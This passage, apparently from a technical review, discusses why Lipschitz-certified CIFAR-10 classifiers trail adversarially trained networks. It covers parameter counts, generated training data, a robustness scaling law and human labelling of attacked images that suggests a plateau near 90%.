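The theorem's parameter requirement does not seem to explain the shortage of capacity on CIFAR-10. The formula assumes inputs with a length of about 1, but CIFAR-10 images have a length of about 30, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 on the usual pixel scale corresponds to about 30 on the theorem's scale. Correcting for this divides the requirement by 900, from n·d (50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters) to under 200,000, well below CHORD LiResNet's 83 million.

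The hidden constants could change this estimate substantially, and the theorem gives only a minimum, which practical networks may far exceed. Still, the estimate doesn't show that current Lipschitz networks are too small for CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. Prach and Lampert certified almost all training images at a radius of 1, which also suggests that network size is not the limit.

Parameter counts alone can't explain the gap. An adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues has 79 million parameters, slightly fewer than CHORD LiResNet, but its clean accuracy is 93.1%, compared with 87.0% for CHORD LiResNet. Bartoldson and colleagues' network reached this accuracy despite training against changes of up to 12 times the usual certification radius. Even the largest LipNeXt, which has more than six times as many parameters as their network, has a slightly lower clean accuracy.

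An adversarially trained network can use its parameters more freely than a Lipschitz network. Adversarial training encourages stable predictions near the training images but lets the network's output change steeply elsewhere. A Lipschitz network must satisfy its bound on every input, even those that look like static. Leino and colleagues proved that a suitable globally Lipschitz function always exists for a finite set of images, but it may be more complicated than one that is only locally smooth. LipNeXt's progress fits this account, since its larger networks gained most when they also had more training data.

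### Data and computation

Too little data explains more of the remaining error than too few parameters, at least for networks trained on the 50,000 real images. Prach and Lampert's networks had much higher certified accuracy on training images than on test images, and each doubling of the training set added about five points.

But adversarial training starts from the same real images as Lipschitz training. Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 to generate more images, as developers of Lipschitz networks do. If the accuracy their network keeps under attack is close to its true robust accuracy, then the 50,000 real images contain enough information to train a far more robust classifier than any Lipschitz network so far.

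Lipschitz classifiers have also trained on far fewer generated images. The generated sets for CHORD LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt contain between one and four million images, whereas the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million different ones. Training that network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

It isn't clear that Lipschitz networks would benefit from hundreds of millions of generated images, because the gains that Altstidl and colleagues measured levelled off at about a million, largely regardless of network size. In adversarial training, by contrast, larger networks made better use of larger generated sets. However, Altstidl and colleagues varied the size of only their two Euclidean designs, and those networks were far smaller than the largest LipNeXt. Training a network of LipNeXt's size on hundreds of millions of images would show whether the plateau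 was a limit of Lipschitz training or only of the networks they tested.

### The plateau near 90%

Attacks can also change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. No classifier should then be expected to give that label, so neither certified accuracy nor accuracy under attack could reach 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues studied this for changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value.

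They first fitted a scaling law to hundreds of adversarial training runs. The networks had between 6 and 316 million parameters and trained on 5 to 100 million generated images, from generators of varying quality. With N parameters and D images of perfect quality, the law for the loss has the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow, but E remains no matter how large both become. B and E are larger for lower-quality images. The fitted law also predicted the losses on two generated datasets that were not used in the fit.

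The law suggested that earlier record-setting networks were too large for the amount of data they trained on, and that network size and data should grow at about the same rate. A network with less than a third of the previous record holder's parameters then beat it by one point using the same amount of training computation.

The law predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% as network size and data grow without limit. Reaching the human level that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their record network used. Extrapolating that far is uncertain, and it assumes that training methods and architectures stay the same.

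The researchers then looked for the cause of the plateau in the images. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to label those images, as altered by the attack. The people got about 64% right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

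Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because too few participants could recognize the original class with enough confidence. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like another class, and most participants made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

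The match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau is suggestive but could be partly luck. Three researchers are a small sample, and they saw only images that had fooled the network. The attack also targeted the network rather than the people, so an attack aimed at human vision might have fooled them more often. The participants also mislabeled some unaltered versions of the images, so some of their errors were not caused by the attack.

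Ambiguity of this kind can't explain much of the gap at the usual certification radius. A change of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by less than one step of the colour scale, whereas the attack in this study can shift each value by up to eight steps. At radius 0.5, the even shift is about 2.3 steps. Adversarially trained networks keep 85% accuracy at that radius, so at least 85% of the images must still be recognizable after the attack. The 52.2% that CHORD LiResNet certifies is well below any limit that ambiguous labels could impose.
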